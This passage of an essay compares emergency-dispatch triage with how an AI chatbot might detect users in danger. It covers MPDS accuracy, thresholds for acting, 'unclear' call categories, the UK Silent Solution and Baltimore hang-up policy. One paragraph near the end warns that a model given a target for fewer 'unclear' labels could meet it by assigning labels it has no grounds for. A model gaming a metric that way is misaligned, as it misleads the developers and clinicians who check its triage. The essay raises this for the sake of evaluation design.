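The area under the ROC curve measures accuracy without having to draw that line. It is the probability that a random patient who proved unstable had a higher priority than a random patient who proved stable, counting a tie as half. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. Nicoletta and colleagues report 0.70 for both Quebec's priorities and the standard MPDS levels. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* reports 0.75 for Geneva, where nurses and paramedics take the calls. By this measure, dispatch priorities distinguish unstable patients from stable ones better than chance, but only moderately well.

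### What to score an agent against

The timing problem would be worse for an agent's developer. Suppose the agent alerts the sister of the user who wrote the "just in case" letter, she drives over, and nothing happens. The user may never have been in danger, or the visit may have prevented a death. If the developer scores alerts by what happened afterwards, every alert that prevented harm will look like a false alarm. In most cases the developer will never learn what happened.

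The alternative is to judge the decision on what the agent could know at the time. Clinicians would read the conversation only up to the decision and say what they would have done. The Stockholm simulations used an expert panel in much the same way. Judging decisions this way answers Scott and Clawson's objection, but it has two weaknesses.

Clinicians disagree with one another. When OpenAI asked mental health experts whether particular model responses were desirable, the experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a response is different from judging danger, but there is little reason to expect clinicians to agree much more often about danger.

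The other weakness is that the clinicians see only the words the agent saw. If a user hides their intent well enough to fool both, the panel will mark the agent's mistake as correct, and only information from outside the conversation can reveal it. The developer therefore needs both the panel, to judge individual decisions, and whatever follow-up it can get, to check whether users given each code turn out to be in danger as often as the code implies.

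The standard used to score a triage decision should also be independent of that decision. Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) examined 6,416 dispatches around Tampere, Finland, in *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, and found a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 71%. But their criteria for a true emergency partly depended on the original priority. A patient who had died counted as urgent after an urgent dispatch and as non-urgent after a non-urgent one. There may be a sensible reason for this rule, such as calls about people who had clearly been dead for some time, but it can count a fatal miss as a correct decision. Clinicians who judge an AI agent's triage should therefore not be told how it ranked the conversation.

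*EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) used a more independent standard, a score based on the patient's recorded injuries. The study matched 3,633 trauma patients to their calls to the Oslo center. Sensitivity for severe injury was 85% and specificity was 11%. Specificity was low partly because the sample came from a hospital trauma registry, which leaves out most people with minor injuries.

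The study is more useful for showing who gets missed. Among the severely injured, the odds of being given a low priority were 1.7 times as high for patients over 66 as for younger adults, and 1.8 times as high for women as for men, after adjusting for how the injury happened. Half of the missed patients had fallen from a low height, which sounds harmless over the phone. An AI agent could similarly miss people whose distress sounds mild, and its average sensitivity would not show this.

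### When an alarm is worth raising

Nicoletta and colleagues note that dispatch has no agreed limit on false alarms. How many are too many depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

Let p be the probability that a person is in danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake if the person is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing is a mistake if the person is in danger, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when

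p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to p > F/(F + M). The threshold for acting is therefore

p* = F/(F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A center with a 10% threshold should send an ambulance with lights and siren to every patient in a group where only 12% will prove unstable. That is the right decision even though overtriage for the group will be 88%. MPDS's defenders are right about this, but they leave out the harm of false alarms. Scott and Clawson end with a comparison to golf, in which it is occasionally fine to putt past the hole but never to fall short. Taken literally, "never" makes a miss infinitely worse than a false alarm, and the center would have to treat every call as an emergency.

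The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a center's choices how much worse it treats a miss than a false alarm. Quebec ranks P3 calls, where 14.0% of patients are unstable, as urgent, and P4 calls, where 6.3% are, as non-urgent. That makes sense if a miss is between 6 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The changes of June 2023 made triage more cautious. Between 2022 and 2023, sensitivity rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%, or around eleven extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught. If the new priorities caused the whole shift, they were worth it only if a miss is more than about eleven times as bad as a false alarm.

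Quebec and Tampere, Finland, triaged psychiatric calls very differently. About 6% of these patients proved urgent in both places, although the two studies used different criteria. Quebec ranked 71% of the calls urgent and missed 13% of the emergencies. The Finnish system did not let call-takers rank a psychiatric call urgent, so it missed all 19 of its emergencies and raised no false alarms among the other 306 patients. The Finnish rule is defensible if a miss is less than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The non-urgent levels still bring an ambulance within 30 minutes or two hours, which makes that more plausible.

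F and M vary. A false alarm does little harm when ten ambulances are idle but a lot when it takes the last one, so F grows with the number of false alarms. M should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If texting a friend would prevent one death in ten, M is a tenth of the harm of a death, and the threshold rises.

F also depends on the action. Asking one more plain question unnecessarily may annoy the user, but texting the user's sister unnecessarily exposes something private and may lose the user's trust. An agent therefore needs a separate threshold for each action, low for asking a question and much higher for telling somebody else.

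Moving a threshold does not make a system better at telling cases apart. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that some content got past the company's safeguards because the classifier, the program that scores messages for risk, underestimated how severe that content was. OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds in response. With the same classifier, a lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also stops more harmless ones.

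### The same accuracy at a lower base rate

Base rates differ enough between dispatch centers to show how much they matter. The accuracy figures below for Perth and Vaud come from Bohm and Kurland, and the base rates for both come from *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre*.

| Place | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth, Australia (MPDS) | 3.3% | 93.3% | 48.6% | 94% |
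| Tampere, Finland | 13% | 85% | 71% | 71% |
| Vaud, Switzerland | 14% | 86% | 48% | 78% |
| Quebec region (standard MPDS levels) | 20.3% | 90.0% | 32.6% | 75% |
| Geneva, Switzerland | 21% | 87.5% | 47.3% | 69% |

Perth has higher sensitivity than Geneva and slightly higher specificity, but its overtriage is 94%, compared with Geneva's 69%. This is because Perth had a lower base rate of emergencies, which depends partly on how strictly each study defined an emergency. Tampere's specificity is more than twice Quebec's, but its overtriage is only slightly lower because a smaller share of its patients had emergencies. Tampere's overtriage would have been below 60% at Quebec's base rate.

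The calculation is simplest with odds, the number of people in danger for each person who is not. An urgent ranking multiplies the odds by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For MPDS in Quebec, that is 0.90/0.674, or about 1.3. An urgent MPDS ranking therefore raises the odds only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.34, and about one urgent ranking in four is correct. A non-urgent ranking is more informative, because it cuts the odds by more than two thirds.

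For chatbots, the best available base rate is still OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% of weekly users. The company warned that this number could change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figure.

This figure is a rough proxy for the share of users in danger. It includes people who mention a plan but are not about to act, and it leaves out people in danger who give no explicit sign, such as the user with the letter. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of *messages* contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a system that judges each message separately starts from a base rate a third as high.

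Here is what happens to 100,000 people when sensitivity stays at 90%:

| | In danger and flagged | Not in danger but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's base rate (20.3%), MPDS specificity (32.6%) | 18,270 | 53,718 | 25% |
| Chatbot base rate (0.15%), MPDS specificity (32.6%) | 135 | 67,299 | 0.2% |
| Chatbot base rate (0.15%), specificity of 99% | 135 | 999 | 12% |

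At MPDS's accuracy, about one flag in 500 would be correct. With a specificity of 99%, far better than any dispatch center in the table achieves for general priority, about one in eight would be correct. Across 900 million users, that specificity would still produce about nine million false flags a week.

Whether a one-in-eight chance of danger justifies acting depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold for acting is 1%, and a 12% chance is well above it. If a miss is only six times as bad, the threshold is 14% and the agent should hold back. Such a flag could justify asking a careful question but not contacting anyone.

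A second check can close much of the gap. Suppose human reviewers read all 1,134 flagged conversations in the last row of the table, confirming 90% of the true cases and dismissing 90% of the false ones. About 120 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, so slightly more than half would be right. But the number of people missed would nearly double, from 15 to about 28. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature works this way, with trained reviewers checking what automated detection flags. In Quebec, nurses reassess low-priority calls (P4 and P7) and redirect some of them to a clinic or a remote consultation.

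The gain is this large only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the agent's. A reviewer who reads the same three messages may misread the same dark joke or quoted song lyric. The user's answer to a further question would give the reviewer information the first check lacked.

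## Calls that no category fits

Every dispatch protocol needs a category for calls in which the call-taker cannot work out what is wrong. Denmark's dispatch index has an "unclear problem" category for these calls, in addition to its 37 specific groups. A call-taker who chooses it must still set a level of urgency, from A (possibly life-threatening) to E (medical advice only), based on whatever the caller has conveyed.

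The "unclear problem" category is intended for 2% to 5% of cases, according to Otten, Rehbock and colleagues (2022) in *The “unclear problem” category*. Actual use is much higher. Møller, Ersbøll and colleagues (2015) found in *Why and when citizens call for emergency help* that it was the most common category in Copenhagen, at 19% of calls. Møller, Jensen and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergency call utilization over a 10-years period* that it was also the most common in Region Zealand between 2013 and 2022, at 22.3%.

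MPDS divides such calls between two complaints. "Unknown problem (man down)" is for calls like one from a driver who has passed somebody lying beside the road and can't say anything more. If the patient is with or near the caller, the call goes under "sick person". The IAED Journal's *Protocol 26* defines a sick person as someone whose complaint fits no other category and who has no "priority symptom", meaning abnormal breathing, chest pain, reduced consciousness or serious bleeding. About 11% of the MPDS calls in its 2023 data were "sick person" calls.

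MPDS also has codes for cases where the call-taker knows what happened but not what state the patient is in. *Unknown Status/Other Codes Not Applicable*, by Clawson, Patterson and Weight, explains one of these, 15-D-9, which covers an electric shock or lightning strike when nobody can confirm that the patient is alert and breathing. It is a Delta code, while unknown status on the "sick person" protocol gets only a Bravo code, presumably because the call-taker knows of no dangerous event.

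### What happened to unclear callers in Copenhagen

Møller, Kjærulff and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult medical emergency call*, linked two years of Copenhagen calls, from December 2011 to November 2013, to national registers of residents' age, origin, illnesses and deaths. They looked first at 78,040 adults, counting one call for each. Call-takers had coded 18% of these calls as unclear, and they set priorities for them quite differently:

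| Urgency level | Unclear problem | Specific category |
|---|---|---|
| A: possibly life-threatening | 18.9% | 47.1% |
| B: urgent, not life-threatening | 70.2% | 46.2% |
| C or D: non-urgent transport | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| E: advice only | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Call-takers who could not name the problem mostly chose the second level. They were also three times as likely to give advice without sending anyone.

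The mortality analysis covered 97,293 calls at levels A and B. At level A, unclear and specific calls had the same death rate after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and several social factors. At level B, the death rate was 26% higher for unclear calls (95% confidence interval 18% to 36%). Møller and colleagues think the difference between levels has to do with speed. About 95% of level A patients in either category got an ambulance with lights and siren, while only 6% to 7% of level B patients did.

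That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, level B includes many minor injuries. In the 2015 study of calls from the same center and period, Møller and colleagues found that wounds, fractures and minor injuries made up 20% of level B calls and accidents another 13%. Patients with an unexplained illness may die more often than patients with a broken wrist, however fast the ambulance arrives. Second, the mortality figures include deaths long after the call. The researchers followed each patient until the next call, death or the end of the study, which works out to about eight months on average. A faster ambulance would not have prevented many of the later deaths.

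The odds of ending up in the unclear category were 34% higher for patients over 75 than for those aged 18 to 30, and 27% higher for patients of non-Danish origin than for Danes. The odds were 21% lower at night than during the day and 8% lower at weekends. Møller and colleagues suggest that older people may find it harder to explain themselves quickly, that language is a barrier, and that call-takers are busier in the daytime. They could not test these explanations because their data described the patient, not the caller or the call-taker. Someone else often calls on the patient's behalf. In a Swedish study they cite, patients made only 7% of the calls.

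### A label that covers very different risks

"Unclear" was often a fair description. Of the unclear patients who reached a hospital within 12 hours, 27% got a first diagnosis from the chapter for unexplained symptoms and findings, compared with 14% of the others. Call-takers can hardly be blamed for failing to identify by telephone a problem that a hospital could not identify with blood tests and scanners.

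Some of these patients were very ill, though. *Which symptoms pose the highest risk in patients calling for an ambulance?* (Ibsen, Lindskou and colleagues, 2021) found that 3.2% of callers with unclear problems in North Denmark died on the day of the call or the next day, compared with 1.5% for possible stroke and 0.7% for chest pain. *Diagnoses and mortality among prehospital emergency patients calling 112 with unclear problems* (Ibsen, Dam-Huus and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,926 such patients taken to hospital in the same region. The group was mixed: 40% left with a non-specific diagnosis, and 3.1% of those died within 30 days. Another 10% had a circulatory disease, and 19.4% of those died.

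Other Danish research points to missed emergencies among unclear calls. Møller and colleagues cite an audit of 18 possibly preventable deaths that followed calls rated below the top priority, and 7 of those calls were unclear. They also cite a study of strokes that call-takers failed to recognize, 47% of which had been coded as unclear. Only 35% of that group got the fastest response.

None of this shows that the label itself harmed anyone. A register records the code but not the conversation, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether the call-taker failed to ask an obvious question or the caller had nothing more to say. Ibsen and colleagues could not find out why their patients' calls were unclear, but they list a bad line, a language barrier and symptoms that fit no group as possible reasons. Researchers would have to listen to recordings, or have call-takers handle the same simulated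 call with and without an "unclear" option, to learn what effect the category has.

### Fewer unclear codes, and perhaps no better triage

From 2015, managers in Copenhagen used staff meetings to discourage use of the "unclear" category. Otten and colleagues examined 296,398 cases from the following years and found that 11.4% were unclear. The number of unclear cases fell from 12,743 in 2017 to 12,261 in 2018 and 8,748 in 2019. By my calculation, the 2019 figure is about 9% of that year's cases, still well above the intended share.

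Otten and colleagues think the meetings probably helped, but they had no record of what staff were told and no comparison group. If call-takers had started to name problems they would once have called unclear, the specific categories should have grown by about 3,500 cases in 2019, but they shrank slightly, from 88,391 to 88,083. Fewer people with vague problems may have called, or more call-takers may have left the field blank, since the study excluded 9% of all cases for missing criteria. Even if specific codes had increased at the right time, that would not prove the codes were correct.

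Cancellations were also more common in unclear cases (34.7% of vehicles sent) than in other cases (29.7%). The most common recorded reason was that the patient did not want to go to hospital. The higher rate could mean that dispatchers had sent too many vehicles, or that some patients lost a vehicle they needed. The study has no data on patient outcomes that would show which explanation is right.

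At the dispatch center in Vaud, Switzerland, "undefined problem" was the keyword for 60% of all missions, according to Dami and colleagues. It accounted for 83.6% of undertriaged missions and 38% of overtriaged ones. Otten and colleagues take this as a sign that such categories lead to more errors of both kinds, but the keyword's share of overtriage was lower than its share of all missions. For undertriage, the fair comparison is with missions sent without lights and siren. Dami and colleagues don't report the keyword's share of these, but their other counts put it between about 71% and 99%. A keyword that common would account for most of the undertriage even if it were no riskier than the others.

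Dami and colleagues add that call-takers may use "undefined problem" even when they aren't confused, because a call-taker who suspects something serious may send an ambulance at once without classifying the call. In 2012 the center replaced the keyword with separate ones for illness and injury "not classified elsewhere".

### Ask again, raise the priority, send someone or call back

When a call fits no category, the easiest step is to ask again. Braunschweiger and Patterson, in a column on the "sick person" protocol, describe a caller whose elderly mother has not been eating. Asked what prompted the call, the caller can only say that her mother is not doing well. After two attempts, the call-taker selects "sick person" and moves on to four questions about priority symptoms, which act as a safety net. More questioning might have helped in some fatal cases. *Dispatch guideline adherence and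 response interval* cites an Italian study of patients who died after their calls were coded as non-urgent. The study found that these calls were shorter and that the call-takers had not collected vital information.

A second question can also destroy information. Reviewers at the organization behind MPDS heard call-takers ask whether a patient was completely alert, get a hesitant reply, and then press impatiently until the caller said something like "Well, I guess so." Braunschweiger and Patterson report that this happened mainly in centers where staff seemed under pressure to reduce overtriage. MPDS now lists 17 descriptions, such as "confused" and "out of it", that override a simple "yes". If the daughter in the kitchen says her father is alert but a bit out of it, he gets a Charlie code. If she gives no clear "yes", the call-taker should treat the answer as "no", which leads to a Delta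 code.

If dispatchers raise the priority of an unclear call, they don't have to get an answer from the caller first. Quebec does this for the "unknown problem" complaint. Nicoletta and colleagues counted 966 such calls, all ranked urgent. Paramedics judged 23% of these patients unstable or potentially unstable, compared with 20% of all patients, so the policy caught every emergency in the group without an unusual rate of false alarms. But these calls were only 1% of Quebec's total.

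The same policy would put far more strain on ambulances in Copenhagen. Møller and colleagues argue that the higher mortality at level B could justify a lower threshold for sending a high-level response to unclear calls. But they also acknowledge that giving every unclear caller the benefit of the doubt could delay ambulances for other patients, when demand is growing and resources are limited. Sending lights and siren to every unclear level B patient in their sample would have added about 9,200 such responses to the existing 34,040, an increase of 27%. It is hard to defend an increase that large when we can't tell from the mortality figures how many deaths it would prevent.

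Sending someone to examine the patient means responders no longer have to rely on the caller's description. *Rendezvous between ambulances and prehospital physicians in the Capital Region of Denmark* reports what emergency physicians found in 561 cases coded as unclear. Just over half were cardiovascular, 18.5% were neurological and 4.3% were psychiatric, and some of the patients were in cardiac arrest. The physicians were evidently going to the more alarming unclear calls, since only 9% of the unclear patients in the register study had a circulatory diagnosis at the hospital.

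Calling back would suit the 9% of unclear callers who got only advice, because their condition may become easier to recognize within an hour. The Danish studies did not measure how well calling back works. An agent could similarly return to the subject later with almost no effort, but only if the user is still there or comes back.

### When another question is worth asking

Asking again is the option an agent will use most, so it helps to work out when it pays. The numbers below are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user is in danger, a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. If the agent acts at once, it is wrong whenever the user is safe, and the expected loss is

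0.95 × 1 = 0.95

Doing nothing is slightly worse, at 0.05 × 20 = 1.00. Now suppose the agent can ask a question that gets an alarming answer from 90% of users in danger and a reassuring one from 80% of users who are safe. It acts only on an alarming answer. Its expected loss is then the cost of the remaining misses plus the cost of the remaining false alarms:

(0.05 × 0.10 × 20) + (0.95 × 0.20 × 1) = 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.29

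Asking the question reduces the average loss by 0.66 per user, before counting the effect of the delay. Only one user in twenty is in danger, so the delay would have to add an average of about 13 to the loss for each of those users to cancel out the reduction. That might happen in a cardiac arrest, but it is unlikely when the delay is one message in a conversation that has lasted a week.

The question is useful only if the answer can change what the agent does. With these values, the threshold formula given earlier puts the cutoff for acting at a 4.8% chance of danger. If the chance starts below about 1.1%, even an alarming answer leaves it under the cutoff. If it starts above about 29%, even a reassuring answer leaves it over, and the agent should act without asking. This is why pressing for a clear answer about breathing was a mistake in the Los Angeles cardiac arrest calls.

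At the other extreme, a typical chatbot user's chance of being in danger starts at OpenAI's 0.15%, and one alarming answer raises it only to about 0.7%. It would take three alarming answers in a row to pass the threshold, and each question would have to add new information. Someone determined to hide a plan will probably deny it all three times.

The calculation so far assumes that every user answers, but some will close the window instead. The loss then depends on who leaves and whether the agent can still help them. In the first column below, the agent alerts someone about every user who leaves. In the other two, it cannot help users who leave, so each one in danger counts as a miss.

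| Share who leave | Anyone may leave; agent can still act | Anyone may leave; agent cannot act | Only users in danger leave; agent cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.01 |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the users in danger. Asking is worse than acting at once when the loss from asking exceeds 0.95, the loss from acting at once. If the agent can still act after a user leaves, asking is never worse, ignoring any harm from the delay. If it can't, asking becomes worse when 93% of all users leave, or when 73% of those in danger do. If every departure also does as much harm as a false alarm, because the user stops confiding in anyone, the 93% threshold falls to 39%.

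These limits are high because a 5% chance of danger is so close to the threshold, where losing the opportunity to act does little harm on average. They drop quickly as the danger grows. When only users in danger leave, the limit is 29% if the initial chance of danger is 10%, and 7% if it is 20%. An agent should therefore be most willing to ask when it is only slightly worried. When it is seriously worried, it should first do whatever requires the user's presence, such as offering a direct connection to a crisis line, and ask afterwards.

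### An "unclear" level for an agent

A user who asks for a letter "for my sister to have, just in case" fits neither "urgent" nor "non-urgent" after one message. An agent with only those two levels has to guess, and its record won't show that it guessed. Telling the model to pick "urgent" whenever it is unsure would be simple, but most of the resulting alarms would be false.

An "unclear" label should be separate from the urgency level. The Copenhagen call-takers had both, yet 70% of their unclear calls went to the same middle urgency level. An agent could avoid this by recording what it does not know. It may be unsure what the letter is for, or it may know that the user has a plan but not whether they are safe tonight. The second case is closer to the MPDS code for an electric shock with an unconfirmed condition, and it deserves a faster response.

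The record should also give the reason no category fit. "Did not answer", "left after the question", "said they were fine but also said goodbye" and "writing in a second language" call for different next steps. The Danish researchers could not explain their unclear calls because nobody had recorded the reasons.

The level also needs a next step and a limit. The agent might ask one plain question, rephrase it once if the answer is vague, and then pass the conversation to a human reviewer or return to the subject when the user next writes. If the user says "yes, I'm safe" but adds something that contradicts it, the case should stay unclear, much as it does in MPDS when a caller says "alert, but out of it." The developer should decide in advance what happens when a user leaves, since the value of asking depends on it. Callers who cannot speak need a separate procedure.

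Finally, a developer who sees too many unclear cases will be tempted to set a target for reducing them. A model can meet that target by assigning specific labels it has no grounds for, so clinicians would need to read a sample of the conversations that used to be labeled unclear and check their new labels. The sample should include many older users and people writing in a second language, since similar patients were the most likely to end up in Copenhagen's unclear category.

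## Silent calls, hang-ups and calls in code

British operators get no reply to their questions on about 20,000 emergency calls a day. Most of these calls are accidents, such as a phone dialing from a pocket or a child playing with the keypad. A few come from people who would be in more danger if they spoke, so Britain lets callers answer with the keypad.

### From silence to the police

All 999 calls go first to an operator at the telecoms company BT, who asks which service the caller needs. According to a guide hosted by Bath and North East Somerset Council, the operator may ask a silent caller to cough or tap the keys, and will connect the call to the police if anything sounds suspicious at any stage.

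If the operator still cannot decide, a call from a mobile goes to the Silent Solution, a recorded police message that lasts 20 seconds. It begins "you are through to the police" and asks the caller to press 55. The BT operator stays on the line and listens. If the caller presses 55, the operator transfers the call to the local police force, where a call handler asks simple yes-or-no questions. Otherwise the call ends. A frightened caller who takes in only the opening words could easily think that help is on its way.

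People seldom dial 999 by accident on a landline, so silent landline calls do not go to a recorded message. If the operator hears only background noise and cannot decide whether help is needed, they connect the call to the police, who should also receive information about where it came from. If the caller hangs up, the line may stay open for 45 seconds in case they pick up again.

An operator who is unsure whether a silent caller needs help therefore ends the call if it came from a mobile but connects it if it came from a landline. The difference makes sense statistically, because silence is stronger evidence of danger on a landline, where accidental calls are rarer. But most callers now get the less forgiving mobile rule. According to the UK government's *999 and 112*, 77.3% of the 37.7 million emergency calls in 2024 came from mobiles.

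### Fifty presses a day

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, published figures for the system in *National campaign to raise awareness of the Silent Solution system* (2019). They look very different from the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures in *Police should review and improve the information given about Silent Solutions* (2016). The table converts the council's totals for October 2016 into daily averages.

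| | Calls a day |
|---|---|
| **NPCC, October 2016** | |
| All emergency calls | 77,400 |
| Sent to the police | 25,800 |
| Sent to the police without a request, because of noise or other circumstances | 1,900 |
| Filtered out | 24,200 |
| **IOPC, 2019** | |
| Silent calls | 20,000 |
| Transferred to the recorded message | 5,000 |
| 55 detected | 50 |

The police chiefs said that about 24,000 calls a day needed filtering "through silent solution", nearly five times the watchdog's figure of 5,000. Their total probably covers more than the recorded message, because they also said the calls were filtered by "processes including" that message. If so, it is more comparable to the watchdog's figure of 20,000 silent calls. The remaining gap could reflect a busy month or a change over three years, or the chiefs may have included hoaxes in which somebody spoke.

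About 1% of callers who reach the recorded message press 55. The share was similar a decade earlier. *When are silent 999 calls cut off?*, a 2008 BBC article by Cacciottolo, reported about 5.5 million silent calls a year and 47,000 presses of 55, or 0.9%. A spokesman for London's Metropolitan Police concluded that only about 0.9% of silent calls were intentional.

That conclusion does not follow. It counts a call as intentional only if the caller pressed 55, so anyone who needed help but did not press is counted as an accidental caller. The miss rate depends on how many of the other 4,950 callers a day were in danger, which the published counts do not show. If all 50 callers who pressed 55 were in danger, and one in 1,000 of the others was too, the recorded message misses about 9% of the genuine callers who reach it. If one in 100 of the others was, it misses about half.

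To narrow this down, someone would have to find out what happened to people whose calls ended. The coroner in the case of Kerry Power, who was murdered in 2013, wrote to the Home Secretary that nobody appeared to have audited or monitored the system's effectiveness. Police Scotland's *Freedom of Information Response* (2025) said that the force does not count silent calls separately, and its category for abandoned and silent calls also includes calls with speech.

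The 2016 figures suggest that far more calls reach the police because of what operators hear than because callers press 55. Operators sent about 1,900 calls a day to the police without a request from the caller, nearly 40 times the daily number of 55 presses in 2019. Some of the calls operators sent were presumably silent landline calls, and nobody reported how many turned out to be genuine.

Listening also has limits. In 2003 a teenager, Hannah Foster, secretly dialed 999 after a man abducted her, hoping that the operator would overhear them. The call was cut off and he murdered her. The Metropolitan Police spokesman told Cacciottolo that the man's voice was audible only after experts enhanced the recording. The article also describes Farah Noor Adams, who made several silent calls in Glasgow in 2005 when she saw a man stalking her. Operators cut them off when she did not respond, and he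 killed her. One reader suggested in the comments that a computer could look for repeated silent calls from the same number, evidence that operators miss when they judge each call separately.

Changes to phones can also change what a silent call means. In June 2023, the Exmouth Journal reported that silent calls to one police force had risen 25% within four weeks. An Android update that added an emergency calling feature had probably caused many misdials.

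### Kerry Power's call

Kerry Power, of Plymouth, had told the police that her former partner was stalking her. Early on December 14, 2013, he entered her house with a copied key, and she dialed 999 from a mobile. The IOPC found that she did not respond to the BT operator's instructions, so the call went to the recorded message. Nobody pressed 55 and the call ended. Her former partner murdered her, then called the police himself later that morning. Devon and Cornwall Police did not learn of her 999 call until after the murder.

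Power had believed a silent call would be enough. Her family said an officer had told her she could call without speaking, because the police had her details and would come. Channel 4 News' *Police failed silent 999 murder victim* reported that the watchdog's investigation had found she was given the wrong advice. According to the IOPC's more cautious 2019 account, investigators could not establish the officer's exact words, but Power clearly did not know she would have to press 55.

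According to Channel 4 News, she appears to have dialed and then put the phone down without ending the call. If so, she may not have heard any of the prompts, and better wording would not have saved her. The investigation also found failures beyond the telephone system. Police had not adequately checked the man's record, which included domestic abuse, and had no proper risk assessments in place for stalking victims.

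Another false belief is that pressing 55 reveals the caller's location. Full Fact's *It’s not true that dialling 55 in a silent 999 call* (2019) reported about 20,000 shares of an image making this claim. Full Fact's *Police can’t automatically track your location if you press 55* (2023) reported more than 38,000 shares of a similar post.

The belief that pressing 55 gives police a caller's location may persist because it is close to the truth. The Metropolitan Police's *How to make a silent 999 call* says that officers will usually be able to find a mobile caller's location. But pressing 55 does not provide it, and the location may not be exact enough to identify one flat in a tower block, so someone who presses 55 and then ignores the police handler's questions could wait for officers who do not know which flat to go to.

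Publicity has not clearly solved the problem. The IOPC's later appeal, *If you’re at risk of domestic abuse, remember the Silent Solution*, says the watchdog's campaign reached more than 16 million people. But it repeats the earlier figure of about 50 presses a day, so it cannot show whether more callers had begun to use 55. In BBC News' *Silent 999 calls*, Lucy Hadley of the charity Women's Aid said that people in extreme distress may not remember everything on a poster.

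### Calling back, or sending someone

New Zealand uses almost the same system on its emergency number, 111. A silent mobile caller hears a recorded message twice, and the call ends if they do not press 55, according to Newshub's *Police reveal what happens if you call 111 but don't speak* (2021). The rules for landlines are stricter than Britain's. The operator asks the caller twice to press any key and ends the call if they press nothing. A caller who gets through can answer the police by pressing keys, according to the University of Waikato's *Silent Solution*, which is written for its students. Many people still do not know about the system. *Did you know NZ has a 'Silent Solution' for 111 calls* (van Soest, 2026) described New Zealanders learning of it from a Reddit post that June.

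Both countries require callers to show that they need help, but an emergency service can instead find out for itself what happened. Baltimore police policy, for example, requires staff to try calling a disconnected 911 caller back three times. If nobody answers, a patrol officer should go to the location.

In November 2026 the department acknowledged that this had not been happening reliably. WCBM's *BPD addressing 911 response practices after officer raises concerns in federal court* (2026) reports that Jordan Thomas, a suspended officer, alleged that colleagues routinely cleared such calls without a visit. Thomas claimed to have seen this 118 times in 37 days while working in the unit that takes reports by telephone. Thomas also described calling back and reaching some people in the middle of a medical emergency or an assault. In one case, children who had sounded as if they were playing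 with a phone were trying to get help for their pregnant mother, who had fallen.

These are allegations in a court filing, and Thomas is in a dispute with the department, which has moved to revoke the officer's police certification. But the department's own review found that its practice on calls with no voice "did not consistently ensure an appropriate patrol response". Fenton (2026) reported in *Baltimore Police are supposed to check on 911 hang-ups* that the department now requires an officer to respond to hang-ups and disconnected calls.

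An older staffing report counted 79,780 hang-ups in Baltimore in 2018, of which 3,811, or 4.8%, led to a patrol response. Many of the other callers presumably answered when staff called back and explained that they had misdialed. Sending an officer to every hang-up would have meant about 219 visits a day. A policy that requires more visits than a department can make encourages staff to clear calls quietly, and the written rule then no longer shows what response callers get.

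Calling back also takes a lot of staff time. Jacques (2025), in *Just 15 per cent of 999 calls it receives are genuine emergencies*, reported that abandoned calls made up 22% of the 2.2 million incidents that reached the Metropolitan Police through 999 in a year. Each took about 15 minutes to check, or roughly 121,000 staff hours in total. About 88% needed no police response. The other 12% is far higher than the 1% of callers who press 55 at the recorded message, though operators are probably more likely to pass an abandoned call to the police when they have already heard something worrying.

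Checking all 4,950 calls that end at the recorded message each day would take about 1,240 hours, at 15 minutes per call. Checking a random one in 100 would take about 12 hours a day and would give the first real estimate of the miss rate within a year.

Calling back can endanger someone if the phone rings beside the person they are hiding from. In the flow chart *Abandoned Call (Landline)* (2016), the Metropolitan Police told operators to phone a landline back only if they did not know the caller's location or had found no known risks. For mobiles, the force told them in *Abandoned Call (Mobile)* (2016) to try calling back at least twice.

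### Texting 911

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a 911 center in an Ohio city of 900,000 people that has accepted texts in English since early 2019. The service is for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and for anyone who cannot talk because of noise or danger. Staff still prefer voice calls because they can hear distress and background sounds. They ask everyone who texts whether they can safely call. The question is sensible, but it also appears on the screens of people who may be hiding their phones.

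The center has since added machine translation for 55 languages. Downing, a social worker who leads a team helping refugee and immigrant victims of crime, went to see it in September 2025 with Court and two colleagues. They brought phrases from real text messages, including slang and typos.

Both colleagues had trouble using the system in their own languages. It handled only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in texts. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The colleague testing Nepali was unsure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the symbols. Messages in non-Latin scripts got through only on the AT&T network.

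Neither the dispatcher nor the person texting can easily notice a bad translation. The dispatcher usually cannot read the original, and the person texting is not told that a machine is translating and never sees the result. No human translator checks the messages, and the supplier had given the center no evaluation data. Court and colleagues found that the service works poorly for some users, but they tested it in a single session and report no error rates, so their study does not establish how often it fails.

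Translation could be especially risky for a coded message, though the researchers did not test this. The code works because something about the request is slightly odd, and a translation that makes the request sound normal would remove that clue.

### The Ohio pizza call

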